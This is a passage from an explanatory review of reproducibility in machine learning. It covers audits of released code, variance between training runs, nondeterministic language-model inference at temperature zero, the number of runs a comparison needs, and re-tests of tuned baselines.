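Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, looked for code linked in 55,377 papers from 2021 to 2025 at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and two computer-vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV. A program extracted the web addresses from each paper, a language model picked the one most likely to hold the paper's code, and the program tried to download it. The model then read the files and recorded whether they contained code for training, testing, or both.

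For ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2024, the model found a likely code link in 7,482 papers. About a quarter of the downloads failed. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that most of the failed links no longer worked or never had, while some pointed to other people's tools. Other repositories held only a short description. That left 4,405 papers, or 49%, with any training or test code. If the share of 2024 papers with code was closer to 50% than 69%, the formula above gives a reproducibility rate of about 55%.

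Estimates of code release therefore depend heavily on what the auditors count.

| Auditors | Papers | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The makers of Paper2Code, a code-writing system | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2024 | Code link in the abstract | 20% |
| Hicsonmez and colleagues | The same conferences and year | Download succeeds and contains training or test code | 49% |
| Coakley and colleagues | Five AI conferences, 2024, experimental papers | Code link anywhere in the text | 69% |

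The availability of working code also varies with the kind of paper. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined repositories for tests of language-model safety and found that 68% of the papers came with scripts that ran and 10% with scripts that did not. People publish benchmarks for others to use, which gives them a reason to release working code. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (Da Ros, Začiragić and colleagues, 2026) examined 168 papers from 2016 to 2025 on search algorithms modelled on natural selection. Only 37% offered anything beyond the paper itself, and only three papers provided enough material to attempt a full reproduction without writing to the authors.

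Reporting can be worse outside the leading conferences. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 papers for nine faults of design and reporting. The papers were drawn at random from an estimated 1,585 on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. The audit found 427 faults in total, and only one paper had none. Almost half the papers gave too little information to be reproduced easily. Evidence from NeurIPS and ICLR alone probably makes applied machine learning look better documented than it is.

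Hicsonmez and colleagues also report that code sharing fell in 2025 at every conference they studied, but their counts support this less firmly than their text suggests. The table gives percentages of accepted papers, calculated from those counts.

| Conference | Any code, 2021 | Any code, 2024 | Any code, 2025 | Training code, 2024 | Training code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 39% | 46% | 44% | 43% | 39% |
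| ICCV | 42% | 48% (2023) | 41% | 46% (2023) | 35% |
| ICLR | 48% | 52% | 51% | 49% | 45% |
| ICML | 31% | 44% | 44% | 40% | 39% |
| NeurIPS | 38% | 51% | 49% | 47% | 36% |

The share of papers with any code barely moved at ICLR and rose slightly at ICML. The share with training code fell at every conference, by more than ten percentage points at ICCV and NeurIPS. Without training code, outsiders can test a released model but cannot check how it was trained. Some of the decline may be delay, since many authors promise code that appears later, if at all, and Hicsonmez and colleagues were still collecting data in January 2026, a few weeks after NeurIPS 2025. A recount in a year would show how much of the decline is real.

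### What is missing from released code

Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *Position*, checked whether repositories contained the files that professional programmers expect. They collected the GitHub links in ICML papers from 2014 to 2024 and in ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2024, and searched each repository's front page for certain file names. In 2024, 95% of the ICML repositories had a readme file, but only about half had a licence. If a repository has no licence, GitHub's terms allow little beyond viewing the code and copying it within the site. Only 39% had one of the two standard files that list the software packages a program needs, although a single command creates either. A minority of authors list packages elsewhere, so the share of repositories that list them is somewhat higher. Very few repositories had automated tests.

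Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, checked whether the code matches the paper, which file names can't show. They ran AuditOwl, a pipeline built on a language model, on 100 experimental papers drawn at random from the NeurIPS 2025 main track. For each paper, an AI agent searched the repository for the code behind each claim. A second, independent pass then tried to refute the agent's findings, and the pipeline kept those that survived. Every finding cites the relevant places in the paper and the code, and for about half the agent also wrote a small program to check the finding.

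Iversen and colleagues retrieved code for 87 of the 100 papers they sampled, far above the 49% that Hicsonmez and colleagues found for the same conference. Their sample included only experimental papers, and the automatic downloads of Hicsonmez and colleagues failed for 2,067 of 5,066 links that year, but these differences may not explain the whole gap. In the 87 repositories, AuditOwl found 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them medium or high severity. It located the code behind every traced result in only 8% of the papers.

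Eleven machine-learning researchers checked 120 of AuditOwl's findings, from 30 papers. They judged two (1.7%) incorrect, and 10% either incorrect or trivial. So the problems AuditOwl reports are usually real. The check does not show how many problems AuditOwl missed, or how often it overlooked code that was there, which would make the 8% too low.

In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) gathered 7,553 complaints that people had posted on GitHub while trying to reproduce 1,149 machine-learning papers. They asked several AI agents to predict these problems from the paper and code alone. With ten guesses per paper, the best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, named the exact problem in 25% of the complaints about ICLR 2026 papers and something related in 58%. GPT-5.5 also scored the predictions, including its own. Even so, an agent that only reads code seems to miss many of the specific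 faults that stop people who run it.

Most of the discrepancies AuditOwl found were missing code or mismatches between paper and code. It also found ordinary bugs and serious methodological flaws.

Authors often release code for a new method but not the scripts that ran the comparisons and produced the tables. Gundersen and colleagues found this problem five times in their replication study, although only seven of the papers they studied came with code. Coakley and colleagues had to drop experiment code as a variable, so the rise from 13% to 69% does not include it.

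When a paper and its code disagree, a reader cannot tell which one matches the experiment behind the reported result. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe researchers who raise a benchmark score by averaging several models, or by running the model on altered copies of each test image, but barely mention this in the paper and leave it out of the released code. In the replication study, the hyperparameters one team had put online were not the ones used in the experiment.

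Some bugs and faults of method are visible only in the code, such as training on test data or skipping difficult test examples. These faults often raise no error message. Li and colleagues divided the users' complaints into immediate crashes, late crashes, silently wrong set-ups and silently wrong numbers. Silently wrong set-ups were the largest class at every conference, making up 52% to 59% of complaints.

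### Errors in the papers themselves

Researchers who try to reproduce a result without the original code depend on the paper being correct. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective errors, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text, but not matters of judgement. One pass listed possible mistakes and a second removed likely false alarms. Across 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal TMLR, this process flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. The average for NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices don't fully explain the rise, because it also appeared in a check of only the first ten pages.

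They then checked 316 flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. To see what the checker missed, they planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and it caught 60%. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. Depending on the venue, the checker marked between 24% and 36% of papers as having at least one mistake that could change how a reader understands the results. One of these papers gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. Over half of the flagged mistakes were in mathematics, where a wrong formula can mislead anyone rebuilding the method.

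### Why authors release incomplete code

Authors gain little from a complete release, because they can get most of the benefit of openness with a link and a readme. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, NeurIPS, ICLR, CVPR and ICCV tell reviewers that looking at submitted code is optional, and no one checks that a link in the final paper leads to anything. Some reviewers give credit for a promise of code. Iversen and colleagues add that reviewers, who are volunteers, rarely have time to read an unfamiliar program.

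In the sample of Hicsonmez and colleagues, papers with code averaged more than twice as many citations as papers without, but this may be because stronger groups share more code. Among repositories that others credited, a fifth received 81.5% of the credits, so most authors who share code can expect few people to build on it.

Completeness also takes time, the obstacle that 77% of Stodden's respondents named. Wolter and Veeramacheneni concede that a group can publish ahead of its competitors by skipping tests and package lists, and they worry that strict rules would lead some authors to withhold code altogether. Often the program's author was an intern or student who has since left. Hicsonmez and colleagues reject both excuses, arguing that if the code is too messy to show, the results may be unreliable too.

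In the replication study by Gundersen and colleagues, poor documentation and missing parts of the code were not associated with failure to replicate. It did matter whether the code was available at all and whether the data were clearly described. With only seven such papers, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that authors embarrassed by messy code do less harm by posting it than by waiting until they have tidied everything.

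Companies have a different reason to withhold code, since it can help a competitor. This should make industry papers less open, and before 2018 they were. Since then, Coakley and colleagues found, papers with at least one industry author have documented slightly more of the seven variables than purely academic ones. They suggest that companies now publish less of their valuable work, and that what they still present at conferences is close to academic research. If they are right, these audits no longer capture the effect of commercial secrecy, because they cover only published papers.

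## Experiments on why repeated runs differ

Authors who release every file may still get a different score when they retrain their own model. To study this, researchers keep the data, code and settings fixed, train the model many times while changing one source of variation, and measure how far the scores spread. To isolate the effect of the starting weights, for example, they change those weights for each run but show the model the same photographs in the same order.

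Researchers usually report the spread in scores across runs as a standard deviation, *s*, which is roughly the typical distance between one run's score and the average. If the scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two-thirds of runs fall within one *s* of the average. The five runs of the invented animal classifier, which scored from 92.7% to 93.4%, have an *s* of 0.27 percentage points.

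### Variation that the seed controls

The random seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. The weights have to start at random because the network's neurons would all learn the same thing if the weights were equal. Runs that start from different weights end with different final weights and make different mistakes.

The order of the data matters because the program adjusts the weights after each small batch and reshuffles the examples before every new pass. Gundersen and colleagues also list dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, as a source of variation. If the program divides the data at random, the seed determines which examples it uses for training and which for testing. Many benchmarks come with a fixed division, so their users never see how much a score depends on how the data is divided.

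The variation from these sources is not additive. The experiments in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) used separate seeds for the starting weights, the data order and the random alterations to training images, with 4,000 training runs for each combination. When training stopped after one pass through the data, *s* was 1.33 points with all three varying, and the variance was 25% to 40% lower with only one varying. In full-length training, varying a single source produced as much spread as varying all three.

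Another experiment in the same paper helps explain this by comparing pairs of networks that were identical except for a slight change to one starting weight. After a short training run, the two networks disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of their predictions, and they disagreed more when the change came earlier. Two networks can disagree this often and still have similar accuracy because they make different mistakes. Training amplifies tiny differences, so almost any source of variation is enough to make a run turn out differently.

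### Two curves from one program

The best-known demonstration of the effect of seeds comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program's actions determine what it sees next, so an unlucky start can leave it learning from poor experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used an algorithm called TRPO to train a simulated runner, HalfCheetah, ten times with the same code and settings but different seeds. They then divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group.

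Henderson and colleagues split ten runs of one algorithm, which differed only in their random seeds, into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked like those of different algorithms. A t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. That p-value exaggerates the evidence, because there are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five and the paper shows only one. The test was also averaged over the whole of training, although neighbouring points on a curve come from the same runs and so are not independent. The experiment shows that an average of five seeds can mislead, but it does not measure how often.

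The demonstration mattered because five seeds was a lot at the time. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every paper on deep reinforcement learning that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five or fewer. Some authors averaged only their best runs. In another experiment by Henderson and colleagues, the algorithm ACKTR scored 44% higher on average than DDPG at making a simulated figure walk. The 95% interval for the improvement ran from −81% to +112%, so five runs of each were not enough to show which was better.

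The choice of implementation also made a difference. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO with the same network and settings. On the HalfCheetah task, the implementations scored 1,939, 834 and 205. On another task, Hopper, the one that had come last scored highest. An independent reproduction may therefore miss the original score because of code details that the paper never mentioned.

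### Variation that the seed does not control

Runs with the same random seed can still differ, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, (1e16 − 1e16) + 1 equals 1, but 1e16 + (−1e16 + 1) equals 0. The exact value of −1e16 + 1 is −9,999,999,999,999,999, but the nearest numbers the format can store are −10,000,000,000,000,000 and −9,999,999,999,999,998. The computer rounds to the first, so the 1 is lost.

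*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a program that added the same eight numbers 10,000 times in random order. The exact sum was zero, but rounding errors produced 102 different totals. Neural networks usually calculate with fewer digits than double precision provides, so their rounding errors are larger.

The order of addition changes between training runs for several reasons. Graphics processors (GPUs) run many calculations in parallel, and for some operations the part that finishes first gets added first. If several processes prepare the training data at once, batches may arrive in a different order even with the same seed. NVIDIA's cuDNN library times several ways of doing a calculation when a program starts and uses the fastest, which may differ between runs. A new library version or a different GPU can also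 divide the sums differently.

In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020), Pham, Qian and colleagues surveyed researchers, few of whom knew of this variance, and also measured it. They trained six image classifiers with three software libraries, using 4,838 GPU hours for 2,304 runs. Each set of 16 runs used the same machine, data and settings. They let the seeds vary in half of the main experiments and fixed them in the other half. The table gives the spread in accuracy, in percentage points, for the software versions and settings with the largest gap between the best and worst run.

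| Network | Adjustable weights | *s*, seeds varying | *s*, seeds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1 | 7,206 | 2.6 | Under 0.1 |
| LeNet4 | 69,362 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| LeNet5 | 107,786 | 38.7 | 0.3 |
| ResNet38 | 565,386 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| ResNet56 | 857,706 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Fixing the seed removed nearly all the spread in the three small networks, which recognize handwritten digits, but made no detectable difference in the three larger ones. Small differences are amplified during training, and rounding alone was enough to make runs of the larger networks diverge. Researchers who want identical runs therefore have to control every source of variation. According to Pham and colleagues, this means loading the data with a single process, setting cuDNN to choose only repeatable methods, and using a single processor thread for some additions. Each step can slow training.

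With fixed seeds, the accuracy of WRN-28-10 ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. Pham and colleagues point out that another team had published an improvement of 0.8 points over this network without accounting for such variation. The gap between the best and worst of 16 runs is normally about 3.5 times *s*, so the comparison is slightly unfair. But 0.8 points is still only about one *s*, and single runs of the two methods could easily differ by that much by chance.

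Their other example compares ResNet56 and ResNet38, which averaged 91.2% and 90.3% over 16 runs each. The worst ResNet56 run scored 90.4% and the best ResNet38 run 91.4%, so in the most extreme case, a team that trained each network once could have found the weaker one better by a full point. If the scores are normally distributed, the weaker network would score higher in about 11% of single-run comparisons.

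Pham and colleagues also found that accuracy on a single class of image could vary much more than overall accuracy. The largest gap they found with fixed seeds was for WRN-28-10, whose accuracy on camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5% between runs. The test set had only 21 camels, so the gap is 11 photographs. With varying seeds, one LeNet5 run recognised none of the zeros and another recognised all of them. These are the most extreme cases, but they should worry anyone who needs a model to recognise one class reliably, such as pedestrians for a self-driving car.

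### Which source is largest

Most researchers who repeat their runs change only the starting weights. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, tested whether this captures most of the variation in results. On five tasks, two with images, two with text and one from immunology, they changed each source of variation 200 times while holding the others fixed. To vary the data, they drew a new training set from the pool of examples each time and tested the model on examples they had left out.

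How the data was divided caused the most variation. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance (the square of *s*), about the same as the order of the data. Bouthillier and colleagues also repeated the search for hyperparameters 20 times with each of three common methods, allowing up to 200 trials per search. On average, repeating the search caused about as much variation as changing the starting weights. A researcher who tunes a method once and then tries several starting weights therefore measures only a small part of the variation.

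Most of the variation due to the data came from the limited size of the test set, which also gave the animal classifier's score a margin of half a point either way. A simple formula for this chance variation closely matched the measured spread in the three tasks where Bouthillier and colleagues checked it. A fixed test set hides the variation because every team gets the same easy and hard examples. A small lead on those examples may not hold on new ones. The total variation was of the same order as the improvements that successive papers reported on these benchmarks.

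The effects of hardware and software were harder to isolate. Bouthillier and colleagues found that results differed between GPU models and between PyTorch versions, so they fixed both throughout. Even then, with every seed fixed, they could not make the image-segmentation task, in which a model labels each pixel, repeat exactly.

### The same prompt at temperature zero

Results can also vary after training. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). At a temperature above zero, the program picks the next token partly at random. The same prompt often gets different answers even at temperature zero, although the program then always picks the most probable token and should give the same answer each time.

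Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four open models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes (the number of prompts processed at once). In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, while on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Each token depends on those before it, so the two answers diverged from there. Longer answers have more opportunities for such a switch. This is one reason that reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps, varied most.

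The largest variation came from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation of its accuracy over the 12 set-ups was 9.15 points, or nearly three problems. With the 32-bit format FP32, it was zero. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points with BF16 and 0.12 with FP32, so much of the 9-point variation on AIME reflects the small size of the test. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who runs a test once at temperature zero, and offer software that stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32.

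Yuan and colleagues attributed the differences to parallel threads that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes that explanation and calls it incomplete. The lab found that when a GPU runs a language model to produce text, the calculation gives identical results every time if the batch is identical. But a public server batches requests that arrive together, and the batch size determines how the software divides up each long sum. A user's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the server. This also fits Yuan and colleagues' experiment, since each factor they varied can change how the sums are divided.

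Thinking Machines Lab tested whether changes in batch size could make a model's answers differ. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model, at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". The lab then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

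In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix raised the time for 1,000 answers from 26 seconds to 42, or about 62%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its own version. Both make answers repeatable only on the same type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that also gives identical results across different types, by using only arithmetic operations that they all round the same way. These fixes help people who run the model themselves, but users of a closed model cannot choose the batch size or the hardware, so they have to send each prompt many times to see how much its answers vary.

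Unrepeatable answers can also disrupt training. In reinforcement learning for language models, one program writes the answers and another uses them to adjust the weights. If the two programs round differently, the second learns from text that a slightly different model wrote. In one experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through training when the lab did not correct for this mismatch. It stayed stable when both programs produced exactly the same numbers, and also when the lab instead applied a standard statistical correction.

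### Seed noise in language-model training

People who train language models usually start from an existing model instead of random weights and fine-tune it, that is, train it further on a smaller dataset. The seed then affects less, mainly the order of the examples and the starting values of any small parts added for fine-tuning, but the results still vary between runs.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared training recipes by their scores, then checked whether the same recipe would give the same score twice by repeating one and changing only the seed. The variance between training runs was about twice the variance due to the limited number of test questions. An error margin based only on the number of questions therefore leaves out the larger part of the uncertainty. Bouthillier and colleagues had found the data to be the larger source, but they used different models and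 tests and also varied the training data. The ranking of sources on one task may not carry over to another.

Reinforcement learning seems to add more noise than fine-tuning on worked examples. *SD-Search* (2026), which describes a way to train models to answer questions by searching, ran three methods with five seeds each, and the one trained on examples was slightly more stable than the two that used reinforcement learning. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), coding agents tried to improve a small language model, and the scores had a standard deviation of one to three points over three seeds on most tests. The largest was 6.9 points, on a programming test. A standard deviation estimated from three runs is unreliable. If the scores are normally distributed, a measured 6.9 is compatible with a true value from about 3.6 to 43.

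*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested whether fine-tuning makes a model more likely to give harmful answers, using five seeds for each model and dataset. Fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score substantially in every case, but the score varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. One run would have been enough to find the effect, but not to tell which of two similar datasets did more damage.

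### How many runs a comparison needs

Averaging several runs reduces the noise. The uncertainty of an average of *k* independent runs, its *standard error*, is *s*/√*k*, so averaging four runs halves the uncertainty of a single run. When two methods have *k* runs each and the same *s*, the standard error of the difference between their averages is *s*√(2/*k*).

Suppose a team wants to detect a true difference *d*. It uses a test at the 5% level, which declares a difference one time in twenty when there is none, and wants 80% power, meaning that it finds a real difference of size *d* four times in five. The test declares a difference when the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be a further 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.8 in total:

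*d* = 2.8 × *s*√(2/*k*), and therefore *k* = 2 × 2.8² × *s*²/*d*² ≈ 16*s*²/*d*²

| True difference *d*, with *s* = 0.5 points | Runs per method |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 |
| 0.5 points | 16 |
| 0.25 points | 64 |
| 0.1 points | 400 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. The figures are slightly too low when *k* is small, because the formula treats *s* as known, while teams have to estimate it from the same few runs. An ordinary t-test requires 6 runs instead of 4, and 17 instead of 16.

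In the invented example, the second team averaged 92.8% with a constant learning rate, and the original authors averaged 93.1%. If both teams' runs have an *s* of 0.27, each team would need about 14 runs to show that the learning rate caused the difference. They had five each, so the last 0.3 points of the gap could still be due to chance.

By the same formula, some published comparisons of language models used too few runs to establish which method is better. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. With that much variation, detecting an improvement of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, 3 points takes 44 and 2 points takes 99. On the programming test in *ParetoRSI-Gym*, the model improved by the agent Claude Code beat the one improved by Codex, another agent, by 6.6 points. If the measured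 spreads are accurate, confirming this lead would take about nine runs each, but there were only three. The average scores in *SD-Search* varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Five seeds were enough to support its lead of 2.4 points over the other reinforcement-learning method, but determining whether its 0.1-point gap with the method trained on examples is real would take about a thousand.

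Reporting only the best run can do more harm than using too few runs. The best of ten normally distributed scores is on average 1.54*s* above the true mean, which is 0.77 points if *s* is 0.5. If two methods are identical, and one team reports its best of ten while the other reports an average, the first will seem about 0.77 points better. A team that reports averages would need 16 runs of each method to detect a real difference of 0.5 points. The score reported for the animal classifier was the best of five runs, which raised it by 0.3 points, or 1.1*s*. Semmelrock and colleagues list this kind of selective reporting among the main barriers to reproducibility.

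### What the formula assumes

The numbers 1.96, 0.84 and 1.54 come from the normal distribution, which Bouthillier and colleagues found described the results on their five tasks well. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, ran a larger check of 186 experiments on image classification and time-series forecasting, each with 100 seeds. The scores often did not follow a normal distribution, especially in forecasting, where unusually bad runs were nearly three times as common as in image classification. The standard error formula still holds for such scores if the runs are independent, but the test's error rates can be wrong when there are only a few runs.

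LeNet5 is the extreme case. Four of its 16 runs with varying seeds failed to learn, scoring below 20%, while the best reached 99.0%. If a quarter of runs fail, a team that trains three times has a 42% chance of seeing no failures. It would then report a high average and a small *s* for a method that often doesn't work. For such methods, the share of runs that fail is more useful than the average, which describes neither the failed runs nor the successful ones.

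The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Runs that share a data split and one set of hyperparameters are not, because those shared choices affect all their scores. Bouthillier and colleagues show that if the scores have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is *s*²/*k* + ρ*s*²(*k* − 1)/*k*. The first term shrinks as the number of runs grows, but the second approaches ρ*s*². With ρ = 0.5, the average of a hundred runs has a slightly higher variance than the average of two independent ones.

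In their experiments, varying only the starting weights gave an estimate at best about as precise as one from two complete repeats, however many runs they added. Varying everything except the hyperparameter search matched the precision of between two and 100 complete repeats, depending on the task, with no extra computation. Their first recommendation is therefore that researchers randomise as many sources of variation as they can.

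They also recommend pairing runs, so that both methods get the same data split and, where possible, the same seeds. A hard test set then lowers both scores and cancels out of the difference. They count how often one method beats the other and require a win rate of at least 75%. Testing for this with false positive and false negative rates of 5% takes 29 paired runs. In their simulations, comparing one run of each method missed about 75% of real improvements of this size, while the paired test missed about 30%.

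### When one run is expensive

Comparing two methods with sixteen runs each means training 32 models. This is affordable for networks like those of Pham and colleagues, whose runs took about two GPU hours on average. If one run takes 10,000 GPU hours, the comparison takes 320,000, and few groups outside the largest companies could pay for it. Repeating the hyperparameter search for each run takes even more computing time. For Bouthillier and colleagues, 100 complete repeats took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for 100 runs that reused the result of one search.

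Training a large model several times is expensive, so teams often measure the noise on a small version. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), which proposes a new design for language models, treats training every model from scratch with several seeds as too expensive and repeats only the smallest, with three seeds per design. The new design had a lower prediction error than all three alternatives, with p-values below 0.005. With only three runs, a 95% interval has to extend 4.30 standard errors either side of the average, compared with 1.96 for many runs, so only differences that are large relative to the noise can be statistically significant.

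This approach assumes that a large model's results vary about as much between runs as a small one's. Coakley and Gundersen's results call that into question, since they found no consistent relationship between size and spread. Larger image classifiers had fewer outliers but no less spread, while smaller forecasting models had less spread but more extreme failures. Three seeds at the smallest scale are much better evidence than none, but a narrow lead at the largest scale still depends on a single run.

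## Fair re-comparisons and data leakage

More training runs make a comparison more precise but not fairer. Even with a hundred seeds for each network, the invented animal classifier would still beat the untuned older network. To find such errors, researchers have to repeat the comparison with equal tuning or check whether information from the test set reached the model.

### How tuning favours the new method

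Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's score is normally distributed across its settings with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 60 combinations of settings will then score on average 2.3 points above a typical one. If a team tunes its own method this way but runs the baseline with a single untuned combination, its method will seem 2.3 points better on average. Unlike picking the best of several seeds, tuning produces a network that really does perform better. The mistake is to credit the method with a gain that came from the search.

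Luck can also inflate the best score if the team chooses the settings by their test scores. If all 60 combinations had a true accuracy of 94% and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 0.55 points too high on 10,000 test images and about 2.5 points too high on 500. Researchers normally avoid this by choosing settings on separate validation data, such as the 5,000 photographs that the classifier's developers set aside.

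### Four re-comparisons, 2017 to 2020

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retested the LSTM, a 1997 network design that reads text one word at a time, against two newer designs that had beaten it. These were the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, which an automated search found among thousands of designs. Melis and colleagues gave all three the same number of adjustable weights and tuned each with the same automatic tool, which needed thousands of trials. The table shows each design's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

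| Design | Penn Treebank, published | Penn Treebank, retuned | WikiText-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

(The published models had 24 to 28 million weights and the retuned ones 24 million.)

When Melis and colleagues retuned the LSTM, RHN and NAS designs, all three improved on Penn Treebank, but the LSTM improved most and went from last to first. Its lead over NAS was 1.4 points of perplexity, which is small but real, since reruns with new seeds led them to judge a gap of 1.0 reliable. Another team working at the same time reached 57.3 with an LSTM. On another dataset, the three designs were nearly level. Melis and colleagues concede that their set-up might somehow favour LSTMs, but think it more likely that the RHN was tuned harder than its rivals when it was first developed, which they call nearly unavoidable.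 Tuning on the right data also mattered, as an LSTM with the best settings for Penn Treebank scored 76.3 on WikiText-2, while one tuned on WikiText-2 scored 65.9 (lower is better).

In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared seven kinds of generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images by training one network to fool another. They gave all seven the same architecture, tried 100 random combinations of settings for each on four image datasets, and retrained the best combination 50 times. Repeating the study would take almost seven years on a single GPU. They measured the distance between the generated and real images, where lower is better, and no method was best on every dataset. WGAN GP was the best on photographs of celebrities, at 30.0, but on handwritten digits it scored 20.3, against 6.7 for the best method. A poor method could beat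 a good one if it had a larger tuning budget.

Lucic and colleagues also found no evidence that any method consistently beat the "non-saturating" GAN of 2014. Their own averages fit this poorly, because one newer method, WGAN, did better than the 2014 design on all four datasets. It led by only 0.1 points on the digits, but by 14 on the celebrities and 5 on pictures of clothing, where the standard deviations were 1.6 to 3.3. The study is therefore better evidence that budgets can decide a comparison than that the newer methods brought no improvement. It also used a single architecture and small images, and Lucic and colleagues warn that differences between the methods might appear on larger images. *StudioGAN* (2022), a software library that covers 30 GANs, includes a shared benchmark on which differences do appear. StyleGAN2, for example, tended to produce more varied but lower-quality images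 than BigGAN.

In research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users, the neglected baselines were much simpler. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 neural methods from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 and obtained working code and usable data for seven. They ran these seven with their published settings and compared them with simple baselines, such as recommending what similar users had liked, each tuned with 35 trials. The simple baselines often beat six of the seven. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the right item in a user's top five 54% of the time, against 42% for the neural method. The seventh method clearly beat the simple baselines but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

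In most of the comparisons by Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, both the baselines and the neural methods had been tuned. The team tuned the baselines itself, and the neural methods' authors had already chosen their settings for the same datasets. The team also read the code and found errors that favoured the neural methods. In two cases, the original authors had used the test set to decide how long to train. A third method, SpectralCF, beat the best simple baseline by 50% on one measure when the team used the data split its authors had released, but lost to every baseline when the team split the data at random, as the paper described. Popular items were far more common in the released test set than a random split would produce, and SpectralCF's authors gave no explanation when asked. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*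 (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) shows how a weak baseline spread from paper to paper. In metric learning, a network learns to place similar images close together, and researchers compare different *losses*, the formulas that measure its error during training. Many papers claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low baseline scores to a 2016 paper whose version of the older losses used only a fraction of the image pairs in each batch. Later authors mostly copied its numbers instead of running the baseline themselves.

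The comparisons had other faults. One widely cited paper started with a stronger network than the methods it was compared with, and that network scored about eight points higher on a dataset of birds before any metric learning. Most authors also had no validation set, and they checked the test score at intervals during training and reported the best one.

Musgrave and colleagues gave 14 methods the same network and image processing, tuned each with 50 trials on validation data, and averaged ten runs. The table shows how often the image closest to a given test image belonged to the same class.

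| Dataset | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products | 73.1% | 76.2% |

"A Metric Learning Reality Check" describes the trend in accuracy since 2006 as roughly flat. Gains of three to four points on two datasets are larger than their error margins, so there was some progress, but far less than a doubling.

### Min-p sampling

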